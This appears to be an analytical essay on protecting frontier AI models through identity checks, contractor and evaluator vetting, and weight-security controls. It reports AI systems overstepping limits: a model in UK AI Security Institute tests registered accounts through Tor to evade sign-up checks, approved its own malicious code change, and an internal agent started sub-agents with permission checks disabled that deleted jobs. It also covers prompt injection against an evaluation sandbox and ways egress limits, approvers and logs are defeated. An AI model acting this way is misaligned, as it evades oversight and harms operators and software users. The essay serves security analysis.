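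Until someone runs such tests, the case for customer checks rests mainly on how they should work in theory. They should deter people with few resources, who can't easily rent identities or buy companies. The case for using them against states and large AI companies is much weaker, because those can afford to do both.

### Legitimate users who fail

The cost to honest customers is easier to see than the benefit, although its size is just as uncertain. Users of OpenAI's forum describe several kinds of failure:

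- a solo developer finished the ID and selfie steps, then found the status "Identity rejected" and no way to try again, in *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*;
- a member of Trusted Access for Cyber opened a new account to meet the security-key rule, passed Persona's check, and still couldn't get access, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*;
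- a user with more than a month of approved access lost it through OpenAI's own mistake, applied again as instructed, and learned that he was now ineligible, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*.

People post on a support forum when something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these stories how often it happens. But OpenAI confirmed part of the last one when it apologised for a technical error in its verification process that had led it to remove access from some members of Daybreak Blue. It told them that reapplying wouldn't guarantee approval. The best product in the government's 2024 study wrongly rejected 10% of genuine users. If OpenAI's check has a similar error rate, it could affect many people.

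When a user fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain the decision, while Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for reaching a person. OpenAI's policy prevents impostors from persuading staff to reverse a decision, but it also leaves an honest user with no way to correct a mistake unless the system offers another attempt.

The requirements also favour large, established organisations. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, and Daybreak isn't available in every country. Anthropic wants the names on an applicant's evidence and application to match, which is awkward for security researchers who have built their reputation under a pseudonym. Some of the people who find dangerous flaws in widely used software are volunteers, who may have to use a model that refuses to help while a well-funded attacker buys access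 from a reseller.

Identity checks also create a collection of passport and face images that others may want to steal. When Anthropic introduced its check, some users worried about how long it would keep their data and what else it would do with them, TechRadar reported. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that its own staff look at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and that nobody uses them to train models. These limits reduce the risk of misuse by Anthropic, but hackers could still steal the images. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into its outside customer-support company and might have taken the ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

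A foreign intelligence service would find such a collection particularly useful if it covered approved security testers. The service would then have the names and faces of people who can use the restricted models, and could choose which of them to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

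## Contractors, evaluators and other outside parties

Outside firms hire many of the people who test restricted models, rate their answers or try to make them misbehave. The AI company may know little about how those firms choose whom to hire. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, discloses what happened when the company relied on vendors to screen these workers.

### Fifty thousand people with the filters off

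AI companies pay large numbers of people to converse with their models and judge the answers, then use the results in training. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping someone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any of this work at Anthropic. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the risk report published by The Next Web.

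Vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted these contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the less advanced of two weapons threats, which comes from people who would need help to make a weapon that already exists. In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to coax harmful answers out of a model. Most of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, so a malicious one could have asked it anything.

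The gap seems to have been an accident. The contractors' traffic carried a software setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off the blocking. It also switched off the log of what the classifiers had flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning for eleven months. The conversations were still saved, so Anthropic was able to search them later.

Anthropic criticized the vendors' screening but did not specify which part was weak. The vendors may not have confirmed applicants' names, or may have confirmed them and asked nothing else. A trained biologist with violent intentions and no criminal record could have applied under his own name, and he would have passed an identity check. He could also have tried several vendors until he found a lax one, as customers can with the firms that set up shell companies.

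### What the later search could find

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It rated 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems;
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming;
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that someone building a biological weapon would need help repeatedly over several weeks.

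The search is good evidence that misuse wasn't common, but it could easily have missed one careful attacker. It was weakest on red-teaming, the job Anthropic thought a malicious person could have got. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so one who wanted the answers for himself would appear to be doing his job. If such a person wrote five of the 378 conversations, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about two times in three, and a reader who did see one might not recognise it as misuse.

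The argument about short conversations isn't conclusive either. Each person averaged about 2,700 exchanges, enough for a long series of short conversations. The search, as described, flagged conversations one at a time, so it could have missed work spread over many of them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that an attacker would need weeks of help. Someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in one conversation.

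After finding this gap, Anthropic considers it more likely that there are similar ones it doesn't know about. In its February risk report, it hadn't treated the platforms these contractors used as a source of risk. The company originally rated the February risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low, and now rates it as low. No other developer has published a comparable account, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic supervised its contractors worse than its rivals did.

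### The key to Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, contractors working on data collection platforms used an API key to reach Mythos Preview. The risk report traces the key to a flaw in one of these platforms. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The contractors went through the vendor's environment, not the service that Anthropic sells to developers. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks.

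Contractors used a restricted model for two weeks before Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip in April. Anthropic then responded quickly, cutting off the access within 90 minutes, but its own monitoring apparently hadn't raised the alarm during those two weeks.

Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and judged the biological risk low. Thezvi agrees and thinks distillation was the likelier danger. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives some support for that view. It found that nobody had misused Fable or Mythos-class models, except in one case of distillation.

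### Whether the April press reports describe the same event

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they found the model by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an outside contractor, and that the group based its guess on data leaked from Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers.

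SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and claimed that the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating possible access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

This is probably the incident in the risk report, but neither Anthropic nor the press accounts confirm it.

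| | Risk report | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
| How it came to light | An outside tip in April | A source who spoke to Bloomberg, which published on 21 April |
| Length of access to Mythos | About two weeks | From launch day, earlier in April, until at least shortly before publication |
| People involved | A few contractors | A handful of forum users, at least one of them a contractor |
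| Outside firm | Data-labelling vendors | A firm that evaluates Anthropic's models |
| Method | A platform flaw that yielded an API key | A contractor's credentials and a guessed address |

The model, the month and the use of a vendor's environment all match. The methods may match too, since an API key is a kind of credential and a reporter could have described the same method less precisely. The timing of the response is harder to reconcile, because Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had access, whereas Anthropic says it ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Fortune may have been repeating what Bloomberg's source said a few days earlier.

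If the two accounts describe one event, people who had never worked for the vendor, and whom it had never screened, also used Mythos Preview. If they describe two events, unauthorised users reached the restricted model through outside firms twice in about a month.

### A criminal's attempt through an evaluation vendor

Some attackers now target outside firms to reach restricted models. Anthropic's September threat report describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that turned to the AI industry after breaking into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

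The attackers began with an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running automated tests. They planted malicious instructions in material that the sandbox processed and obtained the credentials it held, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI providers. They used the stolen keys for their next attacks, so the vendor paid for the computing and the activity appeared to come from the vendor.

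They then used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Their stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. They tried more than a dozen ways, all of which failed, and Anthropic says the attackers never compromised its own systems. That is reassuring about this group, but a state could put far more people and time into the same plan.

An identity check on the vendor's staff would not have stopped the attackers, because they never applied for a job or an account there. They had also defeated such checks in other operations, using bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces and automating the whole sign-up, including identity verification.

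The attackers also built fake verification sites that relayed traffic between a victim and a real verification site. The victim completed a genuine identity check, while the attackers captured the documents and took over the verified session. A liveness test can't stop this, because the right person is in front of the camera. Anthropic doesn't report that the attackers used either method on an AI company, but a company that verifies contractors or customers over the internet could face both.

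### What outside evaluators can reach

Evaluators are a harder case than data labellers because their work often requires deeper access. The fullest study of the risks comes from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and further consultations, 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, and it sorts their access into three levels:

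- black-box access, where they send requests and see only the answers;
- grey-box access, where they see some of the model's internal workings and may be able to train it further;
- white-box access, where they can examine everything, including the weights and training data.

An evaluator with white-box access can have as much access as a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its security can stop sophisticated insiders. But an evaluator who sees only the model's answers may miss dangerous behaviour or misjudge its cause, so a company that limits access to protect its weights also learns less about its model.

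Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each kind of attack. The table shows some of their ratings. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
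| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. At least one seems questionable, because they give no rating to read access that continues after the job ends, although an evaluator who kept that access might copy the weights. But they argue persuasively that stolen credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse. An identity check when the evaluator starts work does little about either problem.

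Hurel and colleagues include screening among dozens of recommended controls. They list security screening of personnel as a defence against theft, and vetting of third parties as a defence against harmful use. They make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for both, but set no standard for either. Joint responsibility could repeat the problem with Anthropic's contractors if each side assumes the other has done the checking. Hurel and colleagues also found that decisions about access "remain ad hoc" and that security expectations are inconsistent.

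The most relevant example from Hurel and colleagues is LLaMA, the Meta model whose leak RAND counted as irreversible. In February 2023, Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They class this as accidental exposure because Meta hadn't intended to publish the model and had protected it poorly. But someone uploaded it deliberately, presumably an approved researcher or someone who got it from one. Approving the researchers didn't prevent the leak, and Meta had no technical means of stopping them from copying the weights once they had them.

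### Test environments connected to the internet

Outside evaluators can do harm even when everyone involved is honest and correctly identified. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm led to a misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models break into real systems from the firm's test environment. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

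The security blogger's commentary describes a challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in late July, deliberately giving models internet access. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The model, rather than any tester, used false identities. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, to get round the sign-up checks, then used a second account to approve its own change.

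### What better identity checks would have changed

The next table separates the causes of these failures from the help that a stricter identity check could have given.

| Failure | Main causes | What a stricter identity check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without filters | A flag that disabled both the filters and their log; weak screening by vendors | Kept out malicious applicants who used false names |
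| Key to Mythos Preview | A flaw in a data collection platform; no internal alarm | Little about the contractors; a fresh check at each login might have stopped people borrowing their access |
| Attack on the evaluation vendor | Test software that obeyed planted instructions and held working keys | Nothing |
| Models reaching the internet | A misunderstanding in one set of tests; deliberate access in another | Nothing |
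| LLaMA leak | Weights sent to researchers without effective limits on copying | Perhaps deterred a leaker who feared being traced |

An identity check could have improved the screening of people only in the first failure, and even there it would have solved only a small part of the problem. To stop a malicious biologist who used his own name, the vendors would have needed to ask about his past and intentions. Working filters would have limited what he could learn, and working logs might have exposed him within days.

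If the vendors had checked everybody with the best product in the US government's 2024 study, and it had performed as it did there, it would also have wrongly rejected about 5,000 of the 50,000. The checks would have helped mostly afterwards. If Anthropic's search had turned up an alarming conversation, the company would have known from the verified name whom to investigate.

Red-teamers are the exception, because some of them can't do their work with the filters on, so a company has to rely more on screening them. There are presumably far fewer than 50,000 of them, so a vendor that can't afford to interview every person who rates answers could still interview the red-teamers, ask why they want the job and call their previous employers.

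## Protections that do not depend on trusting the person

Meta's LLaMA leaked because the company had sent approved researchers a file that anyone who had it could copy. A company that keeps its weights on machines it controls can limit what each person can do with them. These limits apply equally to Peter Hallam, the hypothetical engineer paid by a foreign officer, and to his honest colleagues, so the company doesn't have to work out who is a spy.

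### What each limit stops

Anthropic's February risk report lists ten notable controls on its weights. The table covers most of them and adds two measures from RAND's 2024 study: cutting the number of people with access, and keeping the weights encrypted while a chip uses them.

| Measure | Whom it hinders most | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Self-motivated and careless staff outside the group | A recruit inside the group |
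| Two-party approval | Any insider acting alone | An accomplice, or a colleague who approves without looking |
| Egress limit | Anyone copying the whole file over the network | Patience, several connections at once, or a portable drive |
| Approved devices and physical security keys | Outsiders with a stolen password | An insider at his own desk, or somebody controlling an approved laptop from afar |
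| Approved software only | Careless staff who open malware, and impostors who load it | Misuse of an approved program |
| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | Anyone who has stolen a colleague's open session | An insider who simply logs in again |
| Rules against storing weights elsewhere | Careless staff who make a convenient copy | An administrator who can change the rules |
| Encryption in use | Cloud technicians and system administrators | Flaws in the chip, or approved software that leaks |
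| Central logs with automatic alerts | Insiders who fear being caught | Theft that resembles normal work, gaps in the logs, or false names |

Some of these measures would have hindered the people in earlier cases. A laptop that ran only approved programs might have blocked the KnowBe4 impostor's malware. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents to his personal cloud account. Anthropic has storage rules to prevent that with weights, but a rule about weights doesn't cover documents.

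The rules on devices, software and logins do more against outsiders than against real insiders. Hallam has an approved laptop, his own security key and a good reason to log in every hour. To stop him, the company must rely mainly on the second approver, the egress limit, encryption and the logs.

### How few people, and who approves

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

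If 1 person in 1,000 is a spy, the rate used earlier, a group of 200 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 20 has about a 2% chance. This comparison is fair for people who decide on their own to spy, but it overstates the benefit of a smaller group against a state that recruits. An intelligence service with only 20 possible targets can put ten times as much effort into each of them.

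To reduce the loss of productivity, RAND suggests letting staff use a model through software that does not release the weights file. Most staff who work with a model need its answers or some measurement of its behaviour, and the software can supply both. A company can then let hundreds of people use the weights while allowing very few to copy them.

Two-party approval forces a lone insider to recruit a colleague or deceive one. How well it works depends on who chooses the approver. Suppose an insider has one accomplice among 199 colleagues. The rule never stops him if he can choose his own approver, but if the system picks one at random, he has a 1-in-199 chance of getting his accomplice on each request. However, a randomly chosen colleague knows less about his work and may find it harder to tell a good reason for access from an invented one.

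Approvers can also stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen this among employees who review commands before an AI coding assistant runs them. Almost none of the commands is malicious, so the reviewers have become less cautious, and Anthropic thinks even a simple attempt to make a harmful command look relevant could get past them. People probably take more care over requests for access to the weights, which are less routine. But Hallam's requests would be genuine, since his job requires the access, and an honest colleague would have no reason to refuse them.

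### The arithmetic of a slow connection

An egress limit works because the weights are large. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to copy them out.

| What the thief takes | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Weights at a quarter of the size, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
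| Documents like Ding's, 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| One research memo, 1 megabyte | Under a tenth of a second | 8 seconds |

A thief can shrink the weights file before sending it. Ordinary compression saves relatively little, because trained weights have few of the repeated patterns it removes. Rounding the weights saves more: going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it makes the model somewhat worse. Many companies already round weights to run their models cheaply, and a thief who takes a rounded copy can't shrink it as much.

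The delay helps only if someone is monitoring transfers. If the company had a 5% chance each day of noticing the transfer, it would catch a two-day theft about one time in ten, a 46-day theft about nine times in ten and a 185-day theft almost every time. But Google failed to stop Ding's uploads for eleven months, which is months longer than it takes to move two terabytes at 1 megabit a second.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts about these limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

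Limits on outgoing data are hard to set partly because a popular model has to send out so much. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out four terabytes. If the model's weights took up two terabytes, a limit loose enough for the whole service would let a thief copy them twice a day. A limit on each server works much better. If 10,000 servers share the work, each has to send only 400 megabytes a day, and a thief confined to one server would need nearly 14 years. A thief who controlled 100 servers and took a different piece from each would still need 50 days.

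A thief might also disguise pieces of the weights as the model's answers. Anthropic has built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company says the aim is to be confident that nobody has tampered with the outputs, but the check should also expose smuggled data, because the model wouldn't have produced it.

These protections do not stop a thief from plugging a portable drive into the right machine and carrying two terabytes out in a pocket. RAND's SL4 recommendations therefore ban unauthorised devices and prohibit bringing any device near the machines that store the weights.

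### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Companies can easily encrypt stored weights, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor keeps the data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before the machine receives the key, it must prove that it is running the approved software.

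This is the most direct answer to the dispute over whether Anthropic's cloud providers count as insiders. A technician at the provider could maintain the machine without being able to read the weights, so the AI company would no longer have to rely on the provider to hire trustworthy people.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for use at scale. The ten controls Anthropic listed in February don't include it, but that list covers only notable controls and may leave out others.

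Encrypting the weights while they are in use moves trust from people to the chip, and chips have flaws. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on secure processors that requires less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server, which a cloud technician has. An insider who can approve new software for the protected area could approve a version that copies the weights, so that decision also needs a second approver.

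### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Egress limits do almost nothing to protect research secrets, because a thief can take them without using the company's network, for example by photographing a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's framework to the methods behind AI models, point out that some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on, and could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

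Training methods may also stay valuable for longer than the weights. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A thief who steals a training method can use it to improve every model he trains afterwards, if he has the computers and skilled staff, whereas stolen weights give him only one model.

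Their main defence is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that nobody knows everything. They define five levels of protection to match the five grades of attacker:

- at level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it;
- at level 3, the company formally lists the compartments and who may enter each;
- at level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the most sensitive secrets require two people to be present;
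- at level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a planted employee would still be hard to detect at level 4, but could reach only one compartment's secrets. Their other measures at that level include canary traps, which are false details added to a document to reveal who leaked it, and compulsory holidays, since some schemes are discovered when the person running them is away.

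Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so compartments can slow the work they protect. The most extreme version, at level 5, bans remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures help but are very disruptive, and disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption.

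An internal AI assistant that can read every team's code may reveal one compartment's secrets to a member of another, so a company that separates its staff into compartments has to apply the same limits to its AI tools. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly began by asking the company's own AI assistant which rooms to consider.

### Where these limits need a true identity

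Two-party approval works only if the two accounts belong to different people. A North Korean operator who runs many personas could defeat the rule by getting two of them hired at the same company. Similarly, an AI model in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used a second account to approve its own change to a software project. An identity check that compares each new employee's face with those of existing staff could expose the duplicate persona, but not two real people colluding.

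Logs also depend on identifying people correctly. When a colleague scanned Ding's badge, Google's records showed him in a building when he was thousands of miles away. If an insider uses a colleague's open session, the log will show the colleague's name. Security keys and hourly logins make each entry more likely to show the right person.

Searching records also works only if the activity was recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second report, describes a case in which the company neither logged nor automatically monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs.

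Anthropic found out about the incident because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. An insider who used an agent to copy files would have left no such damage. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. In August, however, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive machines.

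Identity checks depend on these limits too. A check confirms who someone was on the day of the check. The security key and the approved laptop link each later login to the person who was checked, although someone who has rented out his identity can hand over both. When a check fails, the other limits determine how much the impostor can take. An impostor who can only send requests to a model can do far less damage than one who can copy its weights.

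### Whether stricter customer checks encourage theft

A state that wants the abilities of a restricted model can use it through false accounts, distil it or steal the weights. According to the commentary, Anthropic argued in its August report that tighter customer verification and defences against distillation make the first two routes harder, and theft therefore more attractive.

This reasoning holds only if the other routes have become difficult, and it isn't clear that distillation has. Anthropic rewrites some of its models' visible reasoning as shorter paraphrases, which are less useful for training a rival. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced what a copycat model gained in coding and cyberattack skills, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how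 Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions White House claims that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Fable, and Anthropic's September threat report includes one case of distillation from a Fable or Mythos-class model. If those accounts are right, distillers can still reach Anthropic's strongest models.

Before theft becomes the better bargain, customer checks also have to close the price gap between theft and distillation. Suppose a state operation to steal weights costs $10 million, the top of RAND's budget for a standard one, and succeeds one time in five. A successful theft then costs $50 million on average. Renting 24,000 identities for distillation would cost $1.2 million at the price assumed earlier. If the two routes were equally useful, the checks would have to make identities about forty times more expensive to close the gap.

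Stolen weights are more useful than distillation because they provide the whole model without its external safeguards. A state that values this advantage highly already has reason to steal them, however hard customer checks make distillation. The checks change the decision only for a state that was already close to attempting theft. Many distillers are companies that lack an intelligence service's skills and can't switch to theft without their government's help.

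I think the effect is therefore real but small for now. It would grow if defences against distillation improved much faster than the protection of the weights. That is a good reason to strengthen both together, but it doesn't justify leaving customer accounts unchecked. A company could test the argument by comparing how many attempts were made to steal its weights before and after it tightened customer checks, but none appears to have published such figures.

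### What SL4 and SL5 require, and progress so far

RAND's two highest security levels ask for much more than the controls Anthropic listed in February.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | An advanced programme against insider threats; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
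| Technology | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; encryption in use | Storage on a completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key hardware; suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable sources |
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

SL5 also requires protection equal to what the US government demands for its most sensitive top-secret information. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

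In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that it had listed the controls that extreme security would need and had started putting them into use. It had postponed its prototype of isolated working from May to September to harden its ordinary systems first. It also added goals for physical security at data centres, which matter more now that it is building its own.

That is progress on the technology, but it is still well short of SL4. If Anthropic is right that no leading developer can yet withstand state attackers and sophisticated insiders, its rivals haven't reached SL4 either.

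### What to spend on first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a prominent advocate of extreme vetting and security clearances at AI laboratories. The best argument for his view is that people run every technical control. They administer the logs, approve the software and can raise the egress limit, and no network setting can remove a training method from a researcher's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts saw people as the main risk to research secrets and overwhelmingly supported investing in personnel security. But spies are so rare that screening flags many more loyal staff than spies, and a check at hiring can't find an engineer who becomes disloyal three years later.

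RAND's 2024 study recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attacker already has unexpected access. Anthropic similarly recommends that even malicious insiders with the most access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. A company that designs its systems this way can limit a spy without identifying them, and the same limits restrain a hacker with a stolen login, a careless employee and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. This approach seems the better first investment for protecting model weights, because the file is large and stays in a few places. It is weaker for research secrets, which depend more on screening and training staff.

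Others doubt that restricting access to models is worth the drawbacks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that models small enough to fit on a thumb drive are fairly easy to steal, and that closing them would mainly disadvantage America and its allies. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger notes that Mythos 5 remains invitation-only, while GLM 5.3, a Chinese model he considers equally capable, is openly available. If he is right, Anthropic's restrictions hold back honest defenders without denying attackers much.

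The blogger offers no test results for that comparison, and the best open models are generally some months behind. Those months can be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that defend critical software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and an early theft would have ended that head start. Zuckerberg's position has also shifted, and in 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.
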